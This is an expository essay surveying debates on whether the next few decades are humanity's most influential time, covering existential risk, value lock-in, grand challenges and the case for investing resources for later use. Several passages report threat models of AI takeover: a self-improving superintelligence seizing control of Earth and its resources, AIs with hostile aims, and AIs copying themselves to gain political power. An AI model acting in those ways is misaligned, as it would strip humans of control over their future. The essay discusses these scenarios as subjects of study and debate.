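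### Reasons to expect a fall

Parfit and Sagan hoped that settling space would make humanity safer. Thorstad agrees that it would protect against natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total at 1 in 6, so removing every natural risk would hardly change the total. He attributes most of the rest to engineered pathogens and AI. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, and anyone able to infect every human on Earth could probably get the pathogen to Mars too. Settlements light years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from one to another, but people will not build them for many millennia.

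Sagan and Ord also hoped that humanity would become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who still lacks virtues such as patience and unity, and he thinks that civilisation as a whole could acquire them even if individuals stayed the same. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. Greater unity might lead a country with 5% of the world's population to act on behalf of everyone, which would give it twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad thinks this falls far short of what is needed, and in the example above the risk has to fall two hundredfold. The comparison is loose, since a government that cared twenty times as much might reduce the risk by more or less than a factor of twenty. On patience, Thorstad notes that some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but he expects voters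 to reject a government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad thinks the best argument for a fall is probably an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should put more of their effort into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the existential risk at any time is

δ × C^ε / H^β,

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are fixed numbers. If society divides its workers and researchers between the two in the best way, and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety measures lower it, the risk may rise for several centuries but eventually falls towards zero.

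Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. He also doubts that countries will spend the right amount on protecting the world, because each would prefer that the others pay. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, the danger may grow for centuries, so it doesn't make the next few decades decisive.

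Capable AI might end the danger much sooner, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every existential risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but doesn't assess it, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. He therefore leaves unexamined the possible cause of a fall in risk that matters most for the next 20 to 40 years.

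Even a modest chance that the risk will fall also changes the calculation. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it falls as in the example, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, should value removing this century's risk at about 21v. Thorstad's doubts are good reasons for a lower estimate, but only someone very confident that the risk will not fall should put the value as low as v.

If AI did end the period of high existential risk, the time of perils view would be hard to separate from the value lock-in view. A body strong enough to keep that risk low for millions of years could probably also preserve its own values for that long.

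### The first superintelligence

The best-known version of the value lock-in view comes from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In MacAskill's summary, people in the coming decades or centuries will build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, so within days or weeks it might become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It could then control what happened to humanity and to every resource within reach in space. If people have managed to give it human values, human preferences will determine how those resources are used, and if not, the AI's own goals will.

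In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom said that responding to the prospect of superintelligence was quite possibly the most important challenge humanity had ever faced and, whether we succeed or fail, probably the last. He thought human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of this century, which is within the next 20 to 40 years, but that it might come much later.

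Thorstad's calculation doesn't apply directly to this view, because he assumes that nothing of value follows an existential catastrophe. An AI that took control might run a civilisation for billions of years. Its builders' decisions would then matter because they affected how good or bad that civilisation was, even if there had never been any danger of extinction.

The argument depends on one AI getting far ahead of everyone else. If AI improved over several years, competitors would have time to catch up, and the first superintelligence might have to share the world with others. Karnofsky's "most important century" argument depends less on a single winner, because several countries or companies could have the AI that automates science and technology.

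### Grand challenges

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that rapid progress would bring many separate "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They reject the idea that everything depends on whether people can control the first superintelligence. Many people who expect such an AI think humanity will either fail to align it with human interests and lose power permanently, or succeed and let it solve every other problem.

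They expect AI to produce a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years, and think human decisions would not keep up. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would think no faster than before, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

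Some of the challenges involve decisions that would be hard to reverse:

- **Armies.** Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. A dictator with an automated army would not.
- **Digital minds.** Societies will have to decide whether AIs can own property or vote. If every running copy had a vote, most political power would go to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest.
- **Space.** The Sun gives off enough energy in a minute to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes to other stars and galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. Whoever arrives first may be able to keep what they find.
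- **Weapons.** One large aircraft hangar could hold an armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a superintelligent AI that shares people's aims could solve some of these problems. But others will arrive before it does, so concentrating on building that AI and leaving the rest to it would not be enough. For example, an AI that can help someone design a pathogen may exist for years before anyone has an AI they would trust to run the world's defences.

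Some solutions are also possible only in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power after AGI. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will lead has more reason to sign one than a country that has already taken the lead. Institutions also need time to reform. Even with excellent AI advice, human officials would still have to understand it and parliaments would still have to meet.

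These are good reasons to prepare early, but many of the challenges could be serious without deciding the far future. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that society has faced grand challenges before and would face more without an intelligence explosion. A war or a decade of mass unemployment would count as a grand challenge under their definition even if its effects were gone by the year 3000. The long-run argument rests mainly on the challenges that settle who holds power, what values AIs have and who owns space, because the winners might be able to keep what they won.

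### How much this century could settle

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If the events of this century will either raise the chance of the good outcome to 79% or lower it to 21%, and we can't tell which, then the variance we should expect to remain afterward is about a third lower than it is today. Both outcomes would still be possible in 2100, but one would be much more likely than the other.

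On this estimate, later events will settle about two-thirds of what is now uncertain. A third is still a very large share for one century. If civilisation lasted a million years and uncertainty about its future fell at an even rate, each century would settle only 1 part in 10,000 of it. MacAskill also expects AGI to arrive within about two decades if it arrives this century at all, so much of the change would probably happen in the coming decades.

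He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change its value. His candidates include institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, and people who never die. Each could preserve the values of whoever holds power at the time.

MacAskill thinks that human extinction would affect the far future less than people usually assume, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If no such species evolved, he thinks there is still about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction might then be worth about 75% less than it first appears. Parfit assumed in his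 2015 argument that no other civilisation would replace ours. MacAskill's probabilities are guesses about events that nobody has observed, and the 75% reduction holds only if the replacement would be about as good as human civilisation.

AI takeover would probably not leave the universe empty either. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for the long run must therefore judge that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason for people to make that judgment but refuse to judge whether the future would be better if the United States or China dominated the world. He concludes that people who work to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the far future should also care about which humans end up in charge.

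MacAskill's estimate of a third is a personal judgment for which he gives no calculation, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. Variance can also fall without anyone influencing the outcome. If researchers proved that AI takeover was impossible, the future would become less uncertain only because people had learned something that was already true. Someone deciding what to do needs to know how much of the third depends on people's choices, and MacAskill's estimate doesn't show this.

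### Amodei's rite of passage

The view also has supporters among people who build AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opens his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer says her one question for an alien civilisation would be how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is now entering the same stage, which he calls "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

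His timetable is much shorter than Parfit's. He describes a powerful AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away and will very probably arrive within a few. He worries that the AI will have hostile aims of its own, that terrorists will use it to kill on a large scale, that a government or company will use it to seize power, that it will disrupt the economy, and that rapid change will have harmful effects nobody has foreseen.

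Amodei says much less than MacAskill about the far future, and his argument doesn't rely on how many people might live in it. Many of the harms he describes would fall on people alive now. He comes closest to the value lock-in view when he discusses the seizure of power. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what those people will do. Autonomous drones and AI surveillance would remove those limits, and Amodei fears a totalitarian state that its citizens could never escape. A country that was ahead in AI could also use each generation of it to build the next, which might make it very hard for others to catch up.

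Amodei has seen the technology develop from the inside, though he also runs a company that benefits if people think its products are historically important. He believes humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. Like Sagan, he imagines the same story happening on thousands of worlds, and he calls learning to build machines that think "the hardest and final challenge".

He gives little reason to think it would be the final one. He expects AI to keep making mass destruction easier unless people take countermeasures, and he thinks biological attackers have an advantage over defenders, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccination. He hopes trustworthy AI will help prevent later problems but says this is not guaranteed. If it doesn't help, the risk could stay high after the next few decades, and Thorstad's low figures would apply.

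Amodei also warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Such a state might use its surveillance both to reduce existential risk to a low level and to make its own rule permanent.

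## The view that later generations will have more influence than we do

A person who cares about the far future could agree that some people will determine what it is like, but expect those people to live long after us. MacAskill took this position in a paper he circulated in 2020 and published in 2022 as a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy. He concluded that the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "quite unlikely to be true", and that people who want to do as much good as possible should generally invest their resources for later use instead of spending them now.

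The version he tests, which he labels HH, is that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests taking this to mean that we are among the million most influential. He ranks people instead of centuries because people alive at the same time have very different opportunities. For example, a farmer in the Central African Republic may be unable to use an opportunity that a rich donor could.

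HH is stronger than Parfit's claim, which covered the next few centuries. MacAskill prefers this version because a donor has to choose between spending and saving, and has a reason to save whether the best opportunities will come in 2300 or in 3000. He also considers a weaker claim, Restricted-HH, that we are among the most influential of the people who will live over the next thousand years. This is closer to what a donor needs to know, because a donor can't count on passing money on for longer than that. MacAskill thinks Restricted-HH is more plausible than HH but still unlikely.

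### The base-rate argument

MacAskill begins with Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the principle that before you consider any evidence about your place in history, you should treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. For someone in Scotland, the chance of being one of its 100 funniest people is then 100 in 5.4 million. Likewise, if 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, the chance falls to 1 in a million trillion. For Restricted-HH, which covers perhaps 100 billion people over a thousand years, it is 1 in 100,000.

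Evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. The strength of evidence is measured by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that reaches the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3, so reaching 10 million would take fifteen independent trials, all with the same result. The evidence for the time of perils and value lock-in views consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened. MacAskill doesn't see why such arguments should count for much more than one good trial.

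He also calls HH "fishy", meaning that it is improbable and that there is a plausible rival explanation for the evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, so an order's improbability alone gives you no reason to doubt what you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that is fairly plausible and would make the result likely. For HH, the rival explanation is that we are reasoning badly. We notice what is happening around us more than what happened long ago or will happen later, and people who want the world to do more about extinction have a motive to believe that the danger is great.

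MacAskill's example is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords and unify the world, calling the opportunity "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He had a point, since Qin did unify China, but people in many other periods could have made the same claim.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* roughly calculates how much our evidence should raise the probability that we live at the hinge of history. Suppose that in one of the past hundred centuries, people who were not at the hinge would have had seemingly strong evidence that they were. MacAskill thinks this is conservative, given the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. The false alarm rate is then about 1%, so evidence like ours has a Bayes factor of at most 100. A factor of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about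 1 in 1,000. The calculation treats all these cases alike, although someone today might point to a specific technology for preserving values that nobody had during the Reformation.

It is unclear how improbable MacAskill finds HH after weighing everything. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticizes the paper for giving no figures for his prior or his final view, on either version of the claim. The exact probability may make less practical difference than it seems to. In the 2019 post, he thought that even someone who put it at only 0.1% should perhaps devote significant resources to whatever would be best if the claim were true, because so much would depend on it.

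### Objections to the prior

HH assumes that humanity will survive and become very numerous. Mogensen points out that Parfit, by contrast, called our period decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we learned that HH was true, we would know that humanity had a long future, so reducing the risk of extinction this century would no longer be urgent.

Mogensen therefore suggests changing the claim so that it says only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. This greatly changes the prior. Let N be the number of people still to come, counting those now alive, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N for each possible value of N, so the overall prior is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility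 alone contributes

1/10 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000,

which is some thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion, however many people there might be if humanity survives.

Mogensen's arithmetic is correct, but the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. People who hold the time of perils view usually expect a vast future if we get through. Someone who is sure that this is the decisive period and gives humanity a 5 in 6 chance of surviving it must be about 83% confident that we are the hinge of an enormous future. MacAskill had clarified in a March 2020 correction to his post that he was arguing against this combined claim. Averaging in the short futures doesn't make that claim more probable.

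Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly over everyone who will ever live. If extinction or value lock-in happens early, it can't happen later, so he thinks earlier periods should get more of the probability. Under Laplace's standard rule, an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Ord prefers a variant based on the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule or 1 in 4,000 by Ord's. If we count lives instead of years, Ord gets 5% or 2.5%, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Ordinary evidence could easily raise these figures above 10%.

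MacAskill replies that Ord's answer depends heavily on what we choose to count. For example, Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 100 if we start counting with the first farmers. He adds that the rule would have implied that the most influential people had very probably lived already, and that nobody would use it to estimate their chance of being the funniest person ever. These are good reasons not to take the 5% literally. But Ord is estimating whether a decisive event will happen, while MacAskill is estimating whether we are the people best placed to do good. A decisive event could be near even if nobody alive can influence it, so a very low prior on HH shouldn't make us confident that extinction and lock-in are far away.

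In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Shlegeris (2020) argues that most of the improbability comes from our being early. Suppose again that 100 trillion people will live. The chance of being one of the 8 billion alive now is 1 in 12,500. Anyone who believes in such a long future must already accept a coincidence of that size, whether or not this period is important.

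It would then not be very surprising if early people had unusual influence, because there are few of them and, once civilisation has spread through space, any single disaster will leave most of it untouched. The self-sampling assumption limits how likely a random person is to be influential, but allows influence to be concentrated among the earliest people. If the million most influential people are all alive today, a randomly chosen living person has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying that by 1 in 12,500 gives MacAskill's 1 in 100 million. A well-off donor who already wants to help the far future has ordinary evidence of belonging to a small and unusual group, so HH requires much less extraordinary evidence than a Bayes factor of 10 million suggests.

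Shlegeris doesn't think this makes everything normal. If being so early is too great a coincidence, perhaps we aren't early. Humanity's future may be short, or we may be living in a simulation of the past run by later people. Either possibility would reduce the value of trying to help the far future, but neither implies that people who really are early lack influence.

### Early, on one planet and growing fast

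MacAskill accepts that our position is unusual and that this should move us a long way from the prior. Everyone now lives on one planet, so one disaster could reach everyone. The world economy is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread over many stars, so a given sum of money is a larger share of the total. We can also contact almost anyone almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other star system takes more than four years.

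These conditions may last for a long time, though. MacAskill thinks humanity could remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and after that it might stay within the Solar System for much longer. Light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt, so a person could still influence the whole of such a civilisation. Someone born in the year 5000 might have nearly all the advantages we have from being early.

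Economic growth gives a tighter limit. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, which would double it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that the present rate of growth can't last. This is therefore likely to be one of the eighty or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, unless long periods of decline make room for more.

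Some readers objected that people could keep becoming better off without using more material, by finding better ways to arrange what they have. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021), Karnofsky replied that growth would probably slow or stop well before each atom supported several economies the size of today's world economy. Reaching that point would require life to change far more than it has in all of history so far. Our era would still be unusual in that case, because the familiar pattern of steady growth in a recognisable world would have ended.

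Karnofsky thinks the present pattern could end in three ways. Growth could fade, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up until it reached physical limits. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach such limits within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within about 20. This century would then probably have the fastest growth of any century.

MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument for the hinge of history hypothesis. The far future may depend on how people handle a few critical technologies, which they are most likely to discover when they are inventing things fastest. He says that anyone who thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should be at least 10% confident that it falls within our 10,000 years.

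But 10,000 years is a hundred centuries, so spreading that 10% evenly gives 0.1% per century. Even if we were certain that the most influential time was in one of Karnofsky's eighty-odd centuries, but had no idea which, the probability that it falls in the next 40 years would be only about 0.5%. That is far more than 1 in 100 million, but still small. To conclude that the next few decades are unusual, and not just the era, we need a reason to expect that growth is about to accelerate or that a critical technology is close.

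Fast change also makes some long-term work harder. In a stable society, a person could start a project that would produce results in three centuries and expect its purpose to make sense throughout. MacAskill thinks people who care about the long run have an advantage in stable periods, because hardly anyone else bothers with such projects. They lose this advantage when nobody can foresee what the world will be like in thirty years.

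### The inductive argument

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on priors. He claims that people's influentialness has been rising, mainly because they have learned more, and that we should expect learning to continue. The people we could pass resources to will therefore probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 should have done with money meant to do good. Such a person believed in witches who could summon storms, werewolves in Belgium and piles of straw that produced mice. They didn't know about most of the risks that could have ended humanity, and couldn't have done anything about them. MacAskill gives most weight to their moral errors. They thought that slavery was natural and that women and people of other religions mattered less, so their idea of a good cause might have been harmful. He thinks it would have been better for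 them to pass the money on to us.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear-cut, but MacAskill reaches the same conclusion. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. People in 1970 could also do little about engineered pathogens or AI. Even donors who only wanted to help people alive at the time had worse options, because today's cheap medicines were not yet available and people knew less about which kinds of aid work.

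MacAskill lists large gaps in our own knowledge too: how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how well civilisation could recover from a disaster, and how we should evaluate tiny chances of enormous value. If later generations see our knowledge as we see that of people in 1600, our best efforts may turn out to be useless or harmful. He doesn't think everyone should wait forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

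Besides doubting the definition of influentialness, Mogensen finds it odd to say that influence rises over time when earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. He argues that MacAskill can say this only by leaving out investment. He also objects that MacAskill mostly compares the past with the present, and much less often compares one past period with another. MacAskill says little, for instance, to show that people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200, and without a series of such comparisons there isn't much of a trend to project. The argument then rests mainly on the claim that we are more influential than anyone before us, which is itself improbable under the self-sampling assumption.

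Mogensen's most practical objection is that MacAskill tracks how the value of spending changes over time, while a donor choosing between spending and investing needs to know how the two compare. Suppose that a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600, whether it was spent or invested, and that today it does 10 units either way. Spending has become ten times better, as MacAskill says, but the donor still has no reason to prefer investing. To show that investing is better, MacAskill would have to show that its value has stayed higher than the value of spending.

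Mogensen does not try to prove that we live at the hinge of history, and he thinks the people MacAskill criticises are even less clear than MacAskill is about what they mean. His objections still allow a weaker version of the inductive argument. People will probably know more in fifty years than they do now, so a donor who is unsure what to fund has some reason to wait. How strong that reason is depends on whether today's funding opportunities will still exist.

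### Saving for a better time

If later generations will have more influence than we do, the case for waiting to spend money is strong. MacAskill assumes that a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, so it grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years. If its returns also exceed the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of that economy grows about sevenfold. Civilisation would have used up only a tiny fraction of its future in that time. The table applies the same assumptions to shorter periods.

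| Years invested | Size of the fund | Share of the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 40 | 7 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 130 times | 2.7 times |
| 200 | 17,000 times | 7.3 times |

If the decisive events come in ten years, the fund will have time to grow to only about 1.6 times its current size. Saving until then is still worthwhile if a dollar will do at least 61% as much good in ten years as it does today. A donor who expects to learn a lot in the meantime might reasonably wait, but money held until after the decisive events could not influence them.

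Extinction, permanent dictatorship, confiscation or something similar could also make the fund worthless for its purpose at any time. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected gain over 200 years falls from 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold. At 5% a year, the fund's expected value is less than its value today. MacAskill treats the chance of extinction or lock-in as a reason to discount the future, separate from influentialness, so a donor could agree with everything he says about influentialness and still be right to spend now.

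The 17,000-fold figure also overstates the extra good the money would do. MacAskill uses a model of charitable giving by the economist Philip Trammell, in which each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. If what matters is the influence of the donor's heirs relative to everyone else's, the sevenfold increase in the fund's share of the economy may be a better measure.

Shlegeris adds that anyone who relies on the base-rate argument should be uneasy about this plan to invest. If money compounds for centuries, people alive early can do far more good by investing than almost anyone born later. That would make us extraordinarily important, which is the kind of conclusion the base-rate argument gives us reason to distrust. MacAskill avoids a contradiction because his definition of influence covers only direct spending, but it would be just as large a coincidence for us to be among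 those early people.

Shlegeris also distinguishes saving for an unknown purpose from preparing for a particular event. He thinks people will probably be able to do more useful work on the risks from AI when AGI is closer, so it makes sense to spend the years before then training researchers and building a field. This plan is consistent with the main point of the inductive argument, that later people will know more. But it commits the resources to an event that may be a few decades away, whereas a patient fund might hold them for centuries until a better opportunity appeared.

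### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill has since moved much closer to the people he was criticising. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he says he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He contrasts the outside view, which means projecting long-run trends and distrusting any claim that the present is special, with the inside view, which means looking at the mechanism behind a particular change. His earlier arguments took the outside view. Since writing the original piece he has informally compared the two, and he thinks the inside view has consistently done better at predicting the spread of the coronavirus in early 2020, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

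He also singles out the next five to ten years. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects an unusually large amount of the progress towards AGI in that time.

A few successful forecasts, compared informally, are modest evidence, and MacAskill says he wishes he had done the test more formally. He also acknowledges that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, do not share many of his present views. By the standards of his 2020 paper, this evidence could not come close to overcoming a prior of 1 in 100 million. His change of mind makes more sense if he now starts from a higher prior, or thinks our early position in history is the main reason to expect unusual influence, but he doesn't say which when he explains the change. He also doesn't explicitly retract the base-rate argument.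 His claim that these years are special is about the speed of AI progress, and it doesn't settle how much good a dollar can do now compared with later.

He doesn't mention the inductive argument in that explanation, but he keeps part of the argument in his recent work. He still thinks that people can leave many problems to a later superintelligence that understands them better than we do. But he and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't do this with problems that arrive before it does. He also hasn't concluded that an earlier AGI must give people today more influence, and in January 2026 he and Mia Taylor published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

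## The view that the coming decades matter for the people who live through them

About eight billion people are alive now, and most of them will live through much of the next 20 to 40 years. Someone could think these years matter most for that reason alone, even if nothing people do in them affects the far future. Some who hold this view think we owe more to people who exist now than to people who might exist in the future. Others think nobody knows enough about posthumans to plan for them, or that talk of a posthuman future distracts from the problems people have now.

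### What we owe to people who exist

Person-affecting views rest on the intuition that a wrong act must be "bad for" some existing or future person (Parfit's phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*). On these views, a couple who decide not to have a child haven't wronged the child, because there is no child. For the same reason, extinction would be no loss to the people who would otherwise have lived.

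Parfit thought this intuition led to trouble, because our choices affect which people exist. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes when people have children and with whom, so after a century or two almost everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Suppose a country can either protect its environment or wreck it for a quick gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that protecting it will very probably bring a different, better-off set of people into existence rather than make any particular future person better off. People born into the wrecked environment can't complain that they would otherwise have had better lives, because they would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the person-affecting view implies that nobody wronged them, which most people find hard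 to accept. The same reasoning would excuse people who set up a surveillance state in 2040 that still ruled in 2300.

Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, looked for a looser version of the view that would avoid this result. If giving someone a good life counts as benefiting them, then wrecking the environment is worse because it benefits people less. But that version makes the vast number of possible future lives count again. Many defenders of the view also think it would be wrong to create someone whose life contained nothing but suffering. They can say that extinction is no worse because it prevents future lives, but they still have a strong reason to prevent a far future full of misery.

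The non-identity problem has less force over a few decades, since most people who will be alive in 2050 are alive already. A milder view, on which existing people count for more than possible ones, also avoids the problem's worst implications. But the difference in weight would have to be very large for the coming decades to matter more. If a future life counted for a hundredth as much as a present one, the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate would still outweigh everyone now alive by more than a hundred to one.

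In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, Bernard Williams argued that favouring human beings is not a prejudice like racism, because we have no standpoint outside human life from which to judge what matters. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought it would be fair to ask anyone who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" On this view, someone who wants humans to flourish doesn't first have to prove that posthumans would be worse.

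Peter Singer replied that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts too, usually to silence anyone who doubts their own side. Williams's argument also applies equally to humans in 2050 and humans in the year 5000, so it favours the coming decades only if posthumans are going to replace us.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, denies that new forms of life have to displace old ones. He observes that bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and that birds did well alongside mammals. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who regards future AIs as our descendants and says that natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, however strange those descendants are. The biological examples show that old and new forms of life can coexist, but not that they usually do. Many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.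 And the instinct Hanson describes evolved because descendants carry their ancestors' genes, but AIs would not carry ours.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) partly connects concern for present people with concern for the long-term future. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would lose heart. Cancer researchers and people trying to keep a tradition alive, for example, would have little reason to continue. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value now depends on other people living after us, so even someone who cares only about present lives has a reason to care about extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of impatience, similarly distinguishes a person's own death from the extinction of everyone. People who aren't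 purely selfish can partly insure themselves against their own death by having children, but not against extinction.

Scheffler's argument is not enough to establish longtermism. It explains why we need successors, but not why we need 10²⁴ of them or why they should last a billion years. For her work to matter, a cancer researcher needs there to be patients in 2080. She also needs successors who can use what she discovers, which digital minds could not do because they don't get cancer.

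### What we can know about posthumans

Some people would help the far future if they knew how, but think that nobody can know. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007), Vinge says that we may soon create or become creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way. He calls this change the singularity, and says that events after it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If he is right, we can sensibly plan only for the years before the singularity.

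Vinge's claim applies only if the singularity happens. He says that if it doesn't, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very important, and he spends most of the talk on futures without a singularity. His comparison also doesn't rule out every long-term aim. Flatworms couldn't imagine opera, but an asteroid that killed every animal 500 million years ago would have prevented it. We can likewise try to prevent extinction without knowing what our survival would lead to, though writing a constitution for posthumans would be much harder.

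In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden uses "posthuman" for descendants of humans, or of human technology, that have broken away from human society and can act independently of it. He argues that we can't evaluate their lives before they exist, because they might think and feel in ways we can't predict. To find out what those lives are like, we would have to create posthumans or become posthuman ourselves.

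This argument counts equally against people who look forward to posthumans and people who dread them. It does give some reason to wait, because creating posthumans may be irreversible, and a society that waits can still create them later. But the argument doesn't apply to every posthuman future. By Bostrom's criteria, healthy people who lived for 600 years would be posthuman, and we have a fairly good idea of why such lives might be worth living.

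A more general worry is that we don't know the long-run effects of anything we do. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Even minor acts affect who is born, and the effects spread from there, so Lenman doubts that we can ever tell which act has the best consequences overall.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant or to someone who stops one, and with no evidence either way, the two possibilities cancel out. She worries more about cases where we have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it. Saving children from malaria, for instance, affects population size, which could have good or bad effects for centuries. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Mogensen argues that if we take this uncertainty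 seriously, we may be unable to say that giving to a malaria charity does more good than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

Cluelessness is therefore a poor argument for focusing on the near term if all consequences count, since bednets also have unknown long-run effects. It supports that focus only for someone who has a separate reason to ignore those effects. Lenman has such a reason, because he takes cluelessness to show that ethics shouldn't consist of adding up consequences. So does anyone who thinks our duties are mainly to people we can identify.

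### Whether the posthuman will seem ordinary

The futurist Jamais Cascio, in *Your Posthumanism Is Boring Me* (2010), argues that the posthuman future will never arrive, because people get used to each step towards it. His example is in-vitro fertilisation (IVF). When Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, people expected a line of "superbabies". James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had predicted that "all hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world". Instead, IVF became a common medical treatment, often frustrating and clumsy. Cascio expects the same of altered genomes, implants and much longer lives. He thinks people have always used tools to extend their abilities, from thrown weapons to writing, so these technologies will seem "boringly normal" to the people who live with them.

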